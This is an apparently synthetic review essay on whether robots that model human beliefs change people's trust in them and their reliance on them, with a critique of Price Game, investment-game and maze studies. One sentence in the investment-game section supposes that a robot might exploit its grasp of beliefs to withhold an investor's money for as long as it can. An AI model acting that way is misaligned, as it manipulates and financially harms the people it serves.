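# Effects of robots modelling human mental states on user trust and reliance

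## Theory of mind, trust and appropriate reliance

Theory of mind is the ability to represent another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, including beliefs that differ from one's own. A driver uses it when slowing down for a pedestrian who is staring at a phone and probably does not know that a car is coming. According to Leslie (1994), David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978 for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. Engineers have since built robots that keep some record of what a nearby person knows or wants, and other researchers have set up robots that only appear to do so. Experiments can show whether people trust such robots more and, if so, whether they also make better decisions with the robots' help, but this requires precise definitions of a few terms that everyday speech uses loosely.

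### The Sally–Anne test

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind by asking about someone's false belief, meaning a belief that no longer matches the world. The best-known version is the Sally–Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. An experimenter uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, to act out a scene for a child. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

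The right answer is the basket. To give it, the child has to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally last saw it, and answer from Sally's point of view. A child who says "the box" has answered from their own knowledge. Sally has to be absent when the marble is moved, because if she had watched, a child with no grasp of beliefs could answer correctly by pointing at the marble. In the 1985 study, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosed condition chose the basket, and according to Leslie, children can do this from about age four.

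Robot researchers have adapted the false-belief test. *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a version by Zeng and colleagues that uses two small humanoid robots, a toy ladybird and two boxes. One robot wears a blindfold, opaque on some trials and transparent on others, while an experimenter moves the ladybird from the yellow box to the green one. The other robot then has to state where the blindfolded robot thinks the ladybird is. The correct answer is yellow when the blindfold is opaque and green when it is transparent, so a program that always names the old location, or always names the current one, fails half the trials.

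Passing such a test shows only that the robot can keep track of who saw what, not that it knows what a kettle costs or which corridor leads out of a maze.

### What it means for a robot to "have" theory of mind

Researchers apply the phrase to three quite different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

When researchers say a robot has a theory of mind, they sometimes mean literally that it estimates what a person believes or wants and that its behaviour depends on that estimate. Among the methods that Hellou and colleagues review, the easiest to follow is the Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Goodman and colleagues used two such networks to model the Sally–Anne scene. In the first, a person's belief depends only on the state of the world, so when the marble is moved, the model predicts that Sally believes it is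 in its new location, which is the mistake young children make. In the second, belief also depends on what the person could see. Sally could not see the marble being moved, so the model predicts that she still believes it is in the basket.

Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, gave a humanoid robot a network of this kind and tested it on a sticker-finding game designed for preschool children. An informant points to one of two places, and the robot has to decide whether to follow the advice. The network has separate variables for what the informant does and what the informant believes, so the robot can tell a trick from an honest mistake. In a deliberately "immature" setting, the robot infers the informant's belief directly from where they point, so every deception adds wrong data to its later estimates. This work belongs to a line of research on whether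 robots can judge when to trust humans, the reverse of research on human trust in robots.

A robot can also follow a script. Mou, Ruocco and colleagues (2021), in *When Would You Trust a Robot?*, showed participants a video of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, answering a Sally–Anne question. The scripted answer was right in one group's video and wrong in the other's. Other experimenters use a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems autonomous. Both methods let experimenters show every participant the same behaviour and change one thing while holding the rest fixed. But these experiments measure the effect of participants' impressions of the robot. They cannot show that tracking beliefs improves a robot's advice, because the robot did not track beliefs to produce it.

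Mind attribution is a person's belief that a robot has mental abilities, whether or not it has them. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) uses "robot mindreading" for the habit of ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to artificial systems, and is cautious about how often people do it. People may attribute a mind to a machine that does not model their mental states, such as a vacuum cleaner they consider stubborn, and may see a robot with an elaborate model of their beliefs as only a machine.

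Researchers who script a robot to appear to have a mind should check whether participants perceived it as having one. Those who build a robot that tracks people's beliefs should check this too, though a null result on attribution may not matter in their case. If tracking beliefs improves the robot's help, people may come to trust it for its results without ever thinking about its mind. A scripted robot whose advice stays the same can affect trust only through how people perceive it.

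### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (*Human Factors*, 2004) provides the standard definitions. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust slightly differently, as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, but also distinguishes trusting an adviser from acting on its advice.

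The distinction between trust and reliance matters because people can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still thinks the adviser's suggestion is the best option available. A client may also trust the adviser in general and reject one particular tip. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives one estimate of how closely questionnaire answers match behaviour. Participants' scores for how much they relied on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425. The scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a researcher who has only the questionnaire would miss most of it.

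The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire common in robot research, scores performance trust (roughly, whether the robot is capable and reliable) separately from moral trust (roughly, whether it is honest and well-meaning). In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot deliberately violated participants' trust. Moral trust fell sharply (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). Technical faults left only 14 of the 24 participants in that analysis, so the nonsignificant result is weak evidence that performance trust held steady. The difference is still a reason to check which kind of trust an experiment affected.

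Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate distrust with paper-mill operators, some of whom rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

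The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance need not come from excessive trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

Well-calibrated trust is not enough for good decisions. Someone who knows that a robot is right 60% of the time has well-calibrated trust, but cannot tell from that figure whether its current suggestion is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires some way of telling the cases apart. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a machine's errors follow no detectable pattern, the best anyone can do is to follow it always or never, depending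 on whether it does better than they do on average.

### Why a higher acceptance rate is not in itself better

In most experiments on advice, the person answers, the adviser gives its answer, and the person may then change theirs. The acceptance rate is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the adviser's answer. Mou and colleagues use a rate of this kind as their main measure of trust. It comes from the Price Game, in which participants can swap their own price for a robot's.

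Reliance should be measured only in cases where the person and the adviser initially disagreed. If they agreed from the start, the final answer does not show whom the person relied on, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten scored people only on their final answers. This scoring counts someone as over-reliant if they were wrong before the advice, received the same wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the advice did not change their answer.

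In a hypothetical example, two people each disagree with a robot on the same 20 questions. Each question has two possible answers, so exactly one of the person and the robot is right each time. The robot is right in 12 cases and wrong in 8. Person A accepts 9 of the right suggestions and 2 of the wrong ones. Person B accepts all 12 right suggestions and 7 of the wrong ones.

| | Person A | Person B |
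|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 12) | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 8) | 2 | 7 |
| Acceptance rate | 11 of 20 (55%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Under-reliance (right suggestions refused) | 3 | 0 |
| Over-reliance (wrong suggestions accepted) | 2 | 7 |
| Correct final answers | 9 + 6 = 15 | 12 + 1 = 13 |

B relies far more on the robot than A does and makes worse decisions. B accepts eight more suggestions than A, of which three improve the result and five worsen it. A is also much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Someone who accepted 11 of the 20 suggestions at random would average about 10 correct answers, while A has 15. B has 13, only one more than someone would get by accepting every suggestion.

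Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that keep these things apart. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began with a wrong answer and received right advice went on to follow it. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began with the right answer and received wrong advice stuck to their own. A scores 9/12 and 6/8, which is 75% on both. B scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 12.5% on relative self-reliance. In the two-answer case the number of correct answers follows directly:

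correct answers = 12 × (relative AI reliance) + 8 × (relative self-reliance)

For A this gives 9 + 6, and for B 12 + 1.

Whether B's pattern counts as inappropriate depends on the threshold. Schemmer and colleagues set it at complementary performance, where person and machine together do better than either alone. On these 20 questions, the person alone would score 8 and the robot alone 12, so even B meets this threshold, by one answer. The count above also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If refusing a right suggestion did more than five-thirds the harm of accepting a wrong one, as it might well in a search for survivors, B's pattern would be the better one. The acceptance rate alone therefore cannot show whether reliance is appropriate.

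A higher overall score for appropriate reliance does not prove that users have become better at spotting wrong advice, because when most of the advice is right, anything that makes users agree more often will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

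### Two expectations about robots that understand people

A robot that understands people may earn warranted trust by performing better. Mou and colleagues reason that a robot able to estimate others' goals and desires could respond to them faster and more accurately, and that people might trust it more as a result. For example, a robot that knows what someone has not seen can tell them about it. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports that people generally regard robots that reason about human beliefs as more helpful, more socially competent and more trustworthy. These findings are mostly impressions, however, and the same survey adds that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's decisions.

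The rival expectation is that a robot's social skill raises trust beyond what its task skill justifies. Lee and See stress that people respond socially to technology, and cite evidence that users more readily accept software whose apparent personality resembles their own. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar risk with language models, whose fluent, human-like and confident wording can lead users to overestimate their reliability. Similarly, someone who watches a robot pass a Sally–Anne test might wrongly conclude that it must be good at an unrelated task, such as pricing kettles.

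It is often hard to tell whether a result shows warranted or unwarranted trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot failed to grasp an object and then showed full, partial or no awareness of the failure. Participants trusted it more when it showed full or partial awareness, although the grasp failed in every condition. The extra trust therefore seems not to reflect greater skill, but some of it may be deserved, because a robot that notices its own failures can call for help or try again. How much is deserved depends on how the awareness helps later in the task.

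*Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* questions a premise that both camps tend to share, that attributing a mind to a robot has much effect on trust. It relies on a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, in which the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the largest influence on trust. A defender of the premise could reply that the meta-analysis measured people's considered judgement of the robot and missed their emotional trust in it. The paper responds that momentary rapport does not amount to overall trust. This is a fair warning against applying conclusions about human friendships to robots, but it leaves open how much attributing a mind to a robot affects trust.

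Robots that model human mental states may earn warranted trust through understanding or inflate trust through social skill. Either effect would raise trust questionnaire scores and the overall rate at which people accept the robot's advice, but the two differ when the advice is wrong. If the trust is warranted, people should accept more of the robot's right suggestions without accepting more of its wrong ones. If it is inflated, they would accept more of both, and relative self-reliance would fall. To distinguish the two effects, an experimenter has to use a task with known correct answers, record each participant's first answer, and let the robot be wrong some of the time.

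## Watching a robot pass a false-belief test: the price and investment games

Researchers can test whether theory of mind makes people trust a robot by having them watch it take a false-belief test and then deal with it on an unrelated matter. Mou and colleagues presented such an experiment at a robotics conference in September 2020, and knew of no earlier work on the question. A follow-up from the same research programme kept the test but changed the task from pricing household goods to investing money.

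### The two videos

In Mou and colleagues' video, the humanoid robot Pepper sits with two people, Sam and Anne, at a table that holds a cube, a green cup and a blue cup. Anne puts the cube under the green cup and leaves the room. Sam moves it under the blue cup and asks Pepper where Anne will look when she comes back. In one version, Pepper points to the green cup and explains that Anne did not see the move. In the other, it points to the blue cup because the cube is there. In both versions, Anne then comes back, lifts the green cup and wonders where her cube has gone.

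Because of this ending, viewers of the second version see Pepper's prediction fail moments after Pepper makes it. Mou and colleagues call the two robots "high-level" and "low-level" in theory of mind. But the second video shows a robot making a mistake, and people may trust a robot less after any mistake, even one unrelated to beliefs.

Each participant saw one version only, and then sat down across a table from a real Pepper.

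### The Price Game

Rau, Li and Li devised the Price Game for a 2009 study of how communication style and culture affect people's willingness to accept a robot's recommendations. Mou and colleagues took their procedure from a co-author, Debora Zanatto. In her doctoral thesis, *When Do We Cooperate with Robots?* (2019), Zanatto had used the game to compare robots with different bodies.

The game uses 22 common objects. For the first six, the participant only watches. An experimenter puts an object on the table, and Pepper looks at it, turns to the participant, describes it and names a price. For the other 16, Pepper offers two prices, which also appear on the tablet on its chest, and the participant chooses one. Pepper then agrees, or disagrees and asks whether the participant would like to change their choice.

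Pepper agreed with every participant about the same eight objects and disagreed about the other eight, whichever prices they chose. For example, it always disagreed about a gas refill for lighters and always agreed about a cereal bowl. The price options on Zanatto's list were £3.00 or £4.80 for the refill and £2.10 or £3.10 for the bowl.

The main measure is what Mou and colleagues call the trust rate:

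trust rate = (times the participant changed their price) / (times the robot disagreed)

This is an acceptance rate. With eight disagreements per person, each change of mind adds 12.5 percentage points.

Zanatto had calculated the same figure under the name "change rate" and treated it as a measure of the robot's credibility. Her results show that it can easily change for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. In one experiment, 30 people played with both NAO, a small humanoid robot, and Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, which had the same voice and followed the same script. In first encounters, participants deferred to NAO more often than to Baxter (p = 0.003). They also deferred to Baxter more often if they had already met NAO (p = 0.010). Participants who met NAO first deferred to it more often when it looked at them than when it stared straight ahead (p = 0.001).

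Mou and colleagues had Pepper look at participants in both groups, so gaze cannot explain their result. But the measure changes with a robot's body shape and with the order in which people meet two robots, so it probably reflects a general impression of the robot, which a video could alter in many ways.

### One more object in eight

Mou and colleagues recruited 32 students and staff at the University of Manchester and excluded three who did not follow the procedure. Among the remaining 29, those who had watched Pepper pass the test changed their price in an average of 45% of disagreements (standard deviation 24 points), compared with 31% (standard deviation 18 points) for those who had watched it fail. That is about 3.6 of eight objects compared with 2.5, a difference of roughly one object per person.

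The paper reports t(27) = 1.73, p = 0.047 and d = 0.65. The d value means that the groups differed by 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a short video. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the video made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the opposite direction, and for t = 1.73 with 27 degrees of freedom it gives p ≈ 0.095. The result is significant only on the one-sided test.

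The two-sided figure is the better guide. Mou and colleagues did predict that the robot that passed would win more trust, which gives some support for a one-sided test. But a one-sided test is fair only if the researchers choose it before seeing the data and would have treated a large effect in the opposite direction as no finding. Their sample-size plan assumed a two-sided test, and they do not explain the change. An effect in the opposite direction would also have been interesting, because some people might find a robot that tracks their beliefs unsettling and resist its suggestions. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published numbers runs from about −3 to +31 percentage points, so the data fit anything from no effect to a doubling of the acceptance rate.

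### How many participants the experiment needed

A standard approximation gives the number of people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with a two-sided test:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. For d = 0.65, the formula gives about 37 people per group, or 74 in total, whereas Mou and colleagues had 29 in total. If the true effect was as large as the one they observed, their chance of detecting it with a two-sided test was about 40%.

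They had calculated that they needed only 27 participants. They based this on an effect of r² = 0.46 from Zanatto's earlier work and described that effect as medium-sized. But in the thesis, 0.46 is a measure of how well an entire statistical model fits the data from the NAO and Baxter experiment, with the type of robot, the order of meeting and the gaze all included, not the effect of one change on two separate groups. With 27 people split into two groups, the chance of detecting an effect reaches 80% only if the effect is about d = 1.1.

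Small samples also tend to exaggerate reported effects. With 29 people, the observed gap had to reach about d = 0.63 to be significant even on the one-sided test, so any significant result would have looked fairly large, even if the true effect was a third of that size. The estimate of 14 points is probably too high, if there is an effect at all.

### Questionnaires after the game

After the game, participants filled in questionnaires about the robot. Their standardised scores on the trust scale were practically the same, averaging −0.005 after the "pass" video and 0.005 after the "fail" video.

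Mou and colleagues suggest that questionnaires may miss attitudes people are not aware of. A simpler explanation is that none of the six items in Zanatto's version of the trust scale concerns whether the robot knows what things cost. The scale, which also comes from Rau, Li and Li, covers whether the robot was sincere, honest, willing to listen and open to the participant's ideas. A participant could think both robots equally sincere and still have more confidence in one robot's prices. Or the trust scale may be right and the gap in acceptance may be due to chance.

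The paper reports that the robot that passed the test scored significantly higher on credibility (p = 0.003), anthropomorphism (p = 0.044) and perceived safety (p = 0.016). These results are much weaker than they look. The group averages differ by only 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, which would give t-values below 1 with 29 people, but the published t-values are 3.1, 1.9 and 3.2.

The likely explanation is that the tests counted questionnaire items instead of people. In Zanatto's versions of the scales, credibility has twelve items, anthropomorphism five and safety three. One-sided tests that treat each item's average as an observation reproduce all three p-values to the last printed digit. Such a test can show that the two groups' answers differed consistently across the items. It gives no reason to expect the same difference in other people, because the same few participants answered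 every item.

One-sided testing would also explain why the paper lists a difference on one of the two likeability scales as not significant. The robot that passed scored lower on that scale (t = −3.93), and a one-sided test ignores differences in the unpredicted direction, however large. A two-sided version of the same item-based test would have given p ≈ 0.004 in favour of the robot that failed. The questionnaires therefore provide little support for the main result.

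### A robot with no opinion about prices

Even a larger and cleaner study of this design could not show whether people had become better at judging the robot's advice, because Pepper's disagreements did not depend on the prices. If one participant chose £3.00 for the gas refill, Pepper in effect recommended £4.80, and if the next chose £4.80, it recommended £3.00.

If one of the two prices is always correct, then on the eight objects where Pepper and the participant disagree, Pepper is right exactly when the participant is wrong. Pepper's accuracy on these objects therefore depends entirely on the participant's answers, and participants can judge its advice only by their own knowledge of prices. Pepper also behaved the same way regardless of the video, so the robot that passed the test gave no better advice than the one that failed.

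Greater trust could even have made people's answers slightly worse. Suppose a group chooses the correct price 60% of the time and is equally likely to switch to Pepper's price whether right or wrong. Before Pepper objects, they have 4.8 of the eight disputed prices right. If they switch 31% of the time, they end with about 4.3 right, and if they switch 45% of the time, they end with about 4.1. People who switched only on objects they knew little about could do better. Zanatto chose half of her objects because 20 judges had disagreed widely about their prices, so participants had good reason to be unsure about many of them. But Mou and colleagues don't report accuracy, so readers can't work out how often participants accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

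Some participants may also have changed their answers to be agreeable. Pepper asked them aloud, face to face, whether they would like to change, while an experimenter handled the objects. The paper mentions no reward for a correct price, and participants lost nothing by changing an answer. The experiment measures willingness to yield to a robot, which may or may not come from trust in its knowledge.

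### The investment game

In an investment game, people can lose money by trusting the robot. The player decides how much money to hand over, the sum grows, and the robot decides how much to give back. Researchers use the amount handed over to measure trust.

Ruocco and colleagues' *Theory of mind improves human's trust in an iterative human-robot game* (2021) combined this game with the false-belief demonstration. According to the UK Health Research Authority's *THRIVE++* project summary, a single project sponsored by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research planned to use both games to study how people's perception of a robot's theory of mind affects how they interact with it. The 2021 paper is therefore not a fully independent check on the Price Game result.

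Zanatto's version shows how the payoffs work. At the start of each round the player has 10 units of play money and hands over an amount x. The game triples it, and the robot returns a share r of the tripled sum. The player ends the round with

10 − x + 3rx

units. Investing pays only if the robot returns more than a third of what it receives. Below that share the player would do best to invest nothing, and above it to invest everything.

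| Share the robot returns | Invest 0 | Invest 5 | Invest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 80% | 10 | 17 | 24 |

Zanatto had 122 people play 20-round games with NAO robots, and analysed 120 of them. Some played with a "generous" robot that returned 50% to 80% each round, and others with a "mean" one that returned 0% to 30%. Participants invested 8.13 units on average with the generous robot and 4.6 with the mean one. They responded to how the robot treated them, but those with the mean robot still invested nearly half their money, even though every unit invested lost money. The stakes were low, since 30 units were worth 10 pence.

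In the experiment by Ruocco and colleagues, participants saw how the robot did on the Sally–Anne test and then invested coins over several rounds. According to *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), people invested more on average in the robot that showed a higher level of theory of mind, but trust did not differ significantly over the rounds. This summary gives no sample size or amounts, so it does not show how large the effect was.

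The second half of that summary could mean that investments stayed level from the first round to the last, in which case any advantage from the video also lasted. It could also mean that the gap between the groups was too small to be significant in individual rounds and emerged only in the overall average.

The difference matters because repeated rounds let people replace a first impression with experience. Zanatto saw this happen with the robot's voice. Participants first invested more in a robot with a synthetic voice than in one with a natural human voice, but the gap had disappeared by the end of the game. The effect of a video would do little harm if it faded in the same way, since people would soon judge the robot by its returns, but they would lose money if the effect persisted while the robot kept what they invested.

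A higher average investment cannot settle this, because investing more is a good decision with a generous robot but a bad one with a mean robot. An informative version of the experiment would pair each video with each kind of robot and check whether people who had watched the robot pass the false-belief test were slower to stop investing when it cheated them.

The result may depend on the payoffs. In *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019), 96 people each had a robot partner, and both invested with a second robot that acted as banker. The banker tripled their joint investment, returned a share of it, and deducted a penalty if the two had invested different amounts. For instance, if the human put in 4 units and the partner 5, the banker received 27. A 30% return was 8.1 units, minus 1 for the difference, leaving 3.55 each. Participants cooperated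 better with a partner that talked, pointed and looked at them when the banker was stingy, but preferred a silent, still partner when the banker was generous. Any benefit from seeming to have a mind might likewise appear under some payoffs and vanish or reverse under others.

The two games also call for different kinds of trust. In the Price Game, participants wonder whether the robot knows what things cost, which is a matter of performance. In the investment game, they mainly worry about whether the robot will be fair, and passing a false-belief test is poor evidence of that. A robot that understands what people believe might see that an investor expects a decent return, but it might equally work out how long it can withhold money before the investor gives up.

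### What viewers conclude from the test

Neither game reveals what the demonstration made people think of the robot. Two other studies examined this directly, though neither measured trust.

In *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues showed 60 people an online video of a NAO robot taking a similar test, with a ball, a cup and a bag. The robot said where the ball was and where it had been when the first experimenter left the room. The video then stopped, and participants predicted how the robot would answer the question about her belief. Forty-five expected it to answer correctly. Participants then saw the robot pass or fail.

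Participants rated the robot's intelligence before and after the test. Ratings rose among those who saw it pass and fell among those who saw it fail. The 14-point gap in the Price Game could likewise mean that passing raised acceptance, failing lowered it, or both. Mou and colleagues cannot tell which, because they had no group that watched a neutral video or none at all. They state their hypothesis both ways, in one place predicting that the failing robot would lose trust. If most people assume from the start that a robot can pass, a robot that passes may gain little, and much of the gap could come from disappointment with the one that failed.

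Sturgeon and colleagues also asked about specific social abilities. Viewers of the "pass" video rated the robot higher at recognising what people think (p < 0.001) and predicting it (p = 0.001). They also rated it higher at identifying individuals (p < 0.001), which meant remembering who people are and telling them apart, although neither video tested this. Based on the published statistics, the effect was about d = 1.1 for identifying individuals, compared with about 0.9 for predicting what people think. Viewers had apparently formed a broad opinion of the robot from one answer and applied it to skills they had not seen.

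Viewers of the two versions did not differ significantly in how alive they thought the robot seemed, or in how well they thought it recognised human behaviour. But if a single answer about a ball can change people's opinion of a robot's memory for faces, it could plausibly also change their opinion of its knowledge of prices.

People's judgements of a robot's theory of mind also depend on how it delivers its answer. Cimafonte, D'Errico and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Variability and Mental State Attribution*, filmed Pepper in Anne's role, predicting where a human Sally would look for a ball. In some scenes Sally was out of the room when the ball moved, and in others she saw it move. Pepper spoke either in a monotone with stiff gestures or in a lively voice with fluid ones. Viewers tended to credit the livelier robot with more advanced theory of mind, although a livelier voice doesn't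 show that a robot keeps better track of what Sally saw.

Mou and colleagues had Pepper look and point in both videos, which probably kept this factor roughly constant. But they did not ask participants whether the robot understood other people's beliefs. Some viewers of the "fail" video may have attributed the wrong answer to a programming error, and some viewers of the "pass" video may have assumed, correctly, that Pepper was reciting a script.

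### Does failing simply mark the robot as incompetent?

The two videos differ both in whether the robot understands Anne's belief and in whether it answers correctly, so either difference could explain any effect on trust. Mou and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people rated a robot that always performed correctly as more trustworthy than one that made mistakes. A Pepper that miscounted the cups might have lost just as much trust in the Price Game.

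Sturgeon and colleagues found a broad change of opinion, which fits this explanation well. If viewers had learned only that the robot could not represent beliefs, they would have had little reason to doubt its memory for faces. The questionnaires from the Price Game fit less well, because the two groups rated Pepper's intelligence almost equally (standardised averages of 0.037 and −0.039). But those participants rated the robot after a whole session with it, when the video was no longer fresh, and a sample of 29 could easily miss a moderate difference.

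Supporters of the theory-of-mind explanation can point out that the failing robot confused what it knew with what Anne knew. An adviser with that fault might leave out information the listener lacks, or assume that everyone shares its view of the facts. This would be a good reason for caution if the robot were giving directions or explaining a medicine. It has little bearing on the price of a cereal bowl, so the Price Game is a poor test of trust based on a robot's understanding of people.

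An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a test that doesn't involve beliefs. Pepper would be shown a photograph of the table taken before Sam moved the cube, then asked, with the photograph face down, where the cube appears in it. As in the belief test, the right answer is the old location, and a robot that goes by the cube's present position will get it wrong. If people deferred equally rarely to a robot that failed the photograph question and to one that failed the question about Anne, general competence would explain the result. If they deferred less to the robot that failed the question about Anne, theory of mind would have an effect of its own. A further group with no video would show whether passing the test makes people defer to a robot more. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a field study with 123 participants, which varied whether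 the robot had theory of mind and whether it made errors.

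## Choosing a route together: the maze experiments

On the disputed objects in the Price Game, Pepper took whichever side the participant had not chosen, so whether its advice was right depended on the participant's choice. A maze avoids this problem because one corridor at a junction leads towards the exit whatever the participant thinks, and the experimenters can decide in advance where the robot will give wrong advice.

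Maze experiments appeal to researchers in large part because the robot can make errors. In *Teaching robots and humans to trust each other*, a newspaper article from July 2022, Helen Hastie describes maze navigation as one of the fundamental tests in her group's research on trust. She asks how a robot that has unintentionally sent someone the wrong way could detect that it has lost their trust, and how it could regain it.

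*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) had already used a virtual maze to simulate an emergency evacuation. Participants chose whether to use the robot as a guide in each of two rounds. This choice shows whether someone wants the robot's help, but testing whether they would notice a bad turn requires a separate decision at every junction.

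### Three robot personas

Romeo, McKenna and colleagues (2022) compared three robot personas in *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration*, an online study in which people worked with a robot to find a way through a maze. One persona was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one mimicked theory of mind.

The researchers themselves use the word "mimicked", which distinguishes this robot from those that compute what a person believes. In *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind*, Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2024) also group the study with work that simulates theory of mind through scripts or a hidden human operator.

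Thusha Rajendran, a psychologist and co-author of the 2022 paper, described the group's online maze studies to Sean Riley in *The Psychology of Trust*, a podcast recorded in May 2022. He did not name the paper, but his description fits it. The studies used a robot character rather than a physical robot. Participants watched a video that gave them an impression of the robot's theory of mind, then entered a maze that was the same for everyone.

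If the 2022 study used that procedure, it resembles the Price Game experiment, because participants in both watched an introductory video and then received advice on a practical matter. Rajendran himself asked whether it matters if a robot has a mind, as long as it gets someone out of the maze. He also said that a trust experiment needs some jeopardy, which the group had not yet added. A wrong turn in an online maze delays participants by a few seconds, and some may follow a robot just to finish sooner.

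### What "more appropriate" could mean

Romeo and colleagues conclude that theory of mind made people's decisions and trust more appropriate to the robot's competencies. This claim is more interesting but much harder to establish than the one Mou and colleagues made for the Price Game, where people only agreed more with the robot that passed the false-belief test.

The abstract states this conclusion without giving the sample size, the wording of the personas, the share of good suggestions, how often people followed them, or the trust scores. It also does not name the measure on which "appropriate" is based. At least three different results would fit the conclusion, so it can only be reported as the researchers' own claim.

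People's questionnaire scores might have moved closer to the robot's real ability, which would be better trust calibration. The share of suggestions they followed might have moved closer to the share that were right. Or they might have followed more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones, the only one of these results that counts as appropriate reliance.

A hypothetical maze shows how much these can differ. It has ten junctions, each with one right and one wrong corridor, and the robot recommends the right corridor at seven of them.

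| | Follows everything | Follows seven at random | Can partly tell good from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right suggestions followed (of 7) | 7 | 4.9 on average | 6 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (of 3) | 3 | 2.1 on average | 1 |
| Correct turns | 7 | 5.8 on average | 8 |

The person in the middle column follows the robot at a rate that matches its accuracy, but does worse than someone who always follows it. The person in the last column follows it equally often and does best of all. A matching follow rate therefore doesn't show whether a person can judge when to follow the robot.

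The phrase "with respect to the competencies of the robot" sounds more like calibration than like telling good suggestions from bad, though an abstract is weak evidence for such a fine distinction. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the theory-of-mind persona raised or lowered trust. More appropriate trust could mean more trust if the robot was mostly right, but would mean less if it performed poorly. Andriella and colleagues write that Mou and colleagues found "similar results", but that is true only if trust went up.

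### Why the technical persona matters

If the study had compared only the neutral persona with the one that mimicked theory of mind, any difference could have come from either the robot's talk about its partner's mind or the reasons it gave. A robot that mentions what its partner wants or knows is usually also giving a reason for its advice, and reasons can affect people even when they don't refer to anyone's mind.

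Three of the researchers had already found something similar in *Transparency in HRI* (Nesset, Robb and colleagues, 2021), which studied a scenario where a robot assesses a suspected Covid-19 patient arriving at a hospital. The robot's errors affected trust, but the effect depended on how transparent the interaction was. High transparency also led participants to make better-informed decisions about their health. In the abstract, the researchers attribute these effects to transparency and do not mention theory of mind.

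In an invented example, all three robots recommend the left corridor. The neutral robot says only "left". The technical robot adds that its range sensor detects no wall for four metres. The robot that mimics theory of mind instead adds that it knows its partner wants to get out quickly and cannot see round the corner. A difference in how people respond to the neutral and technical robots would show the effect of giving a reason. A difference between the technical robot and the one that mimics theory of mind would come closer to showing what referring to the partner's mental state adds.

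It would only come closer, because jargon may itself confuse people or impress them. If participants did better with the theory-of-mind persona, they may have found it easier to understand. A fourth robot that gave its reasons in plain words and spoke only about the corridors would have addressed this problem. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the theory-of-mind persona differed from the technical one or only from the neutral one, and the interpretation depends heavily on which it was.

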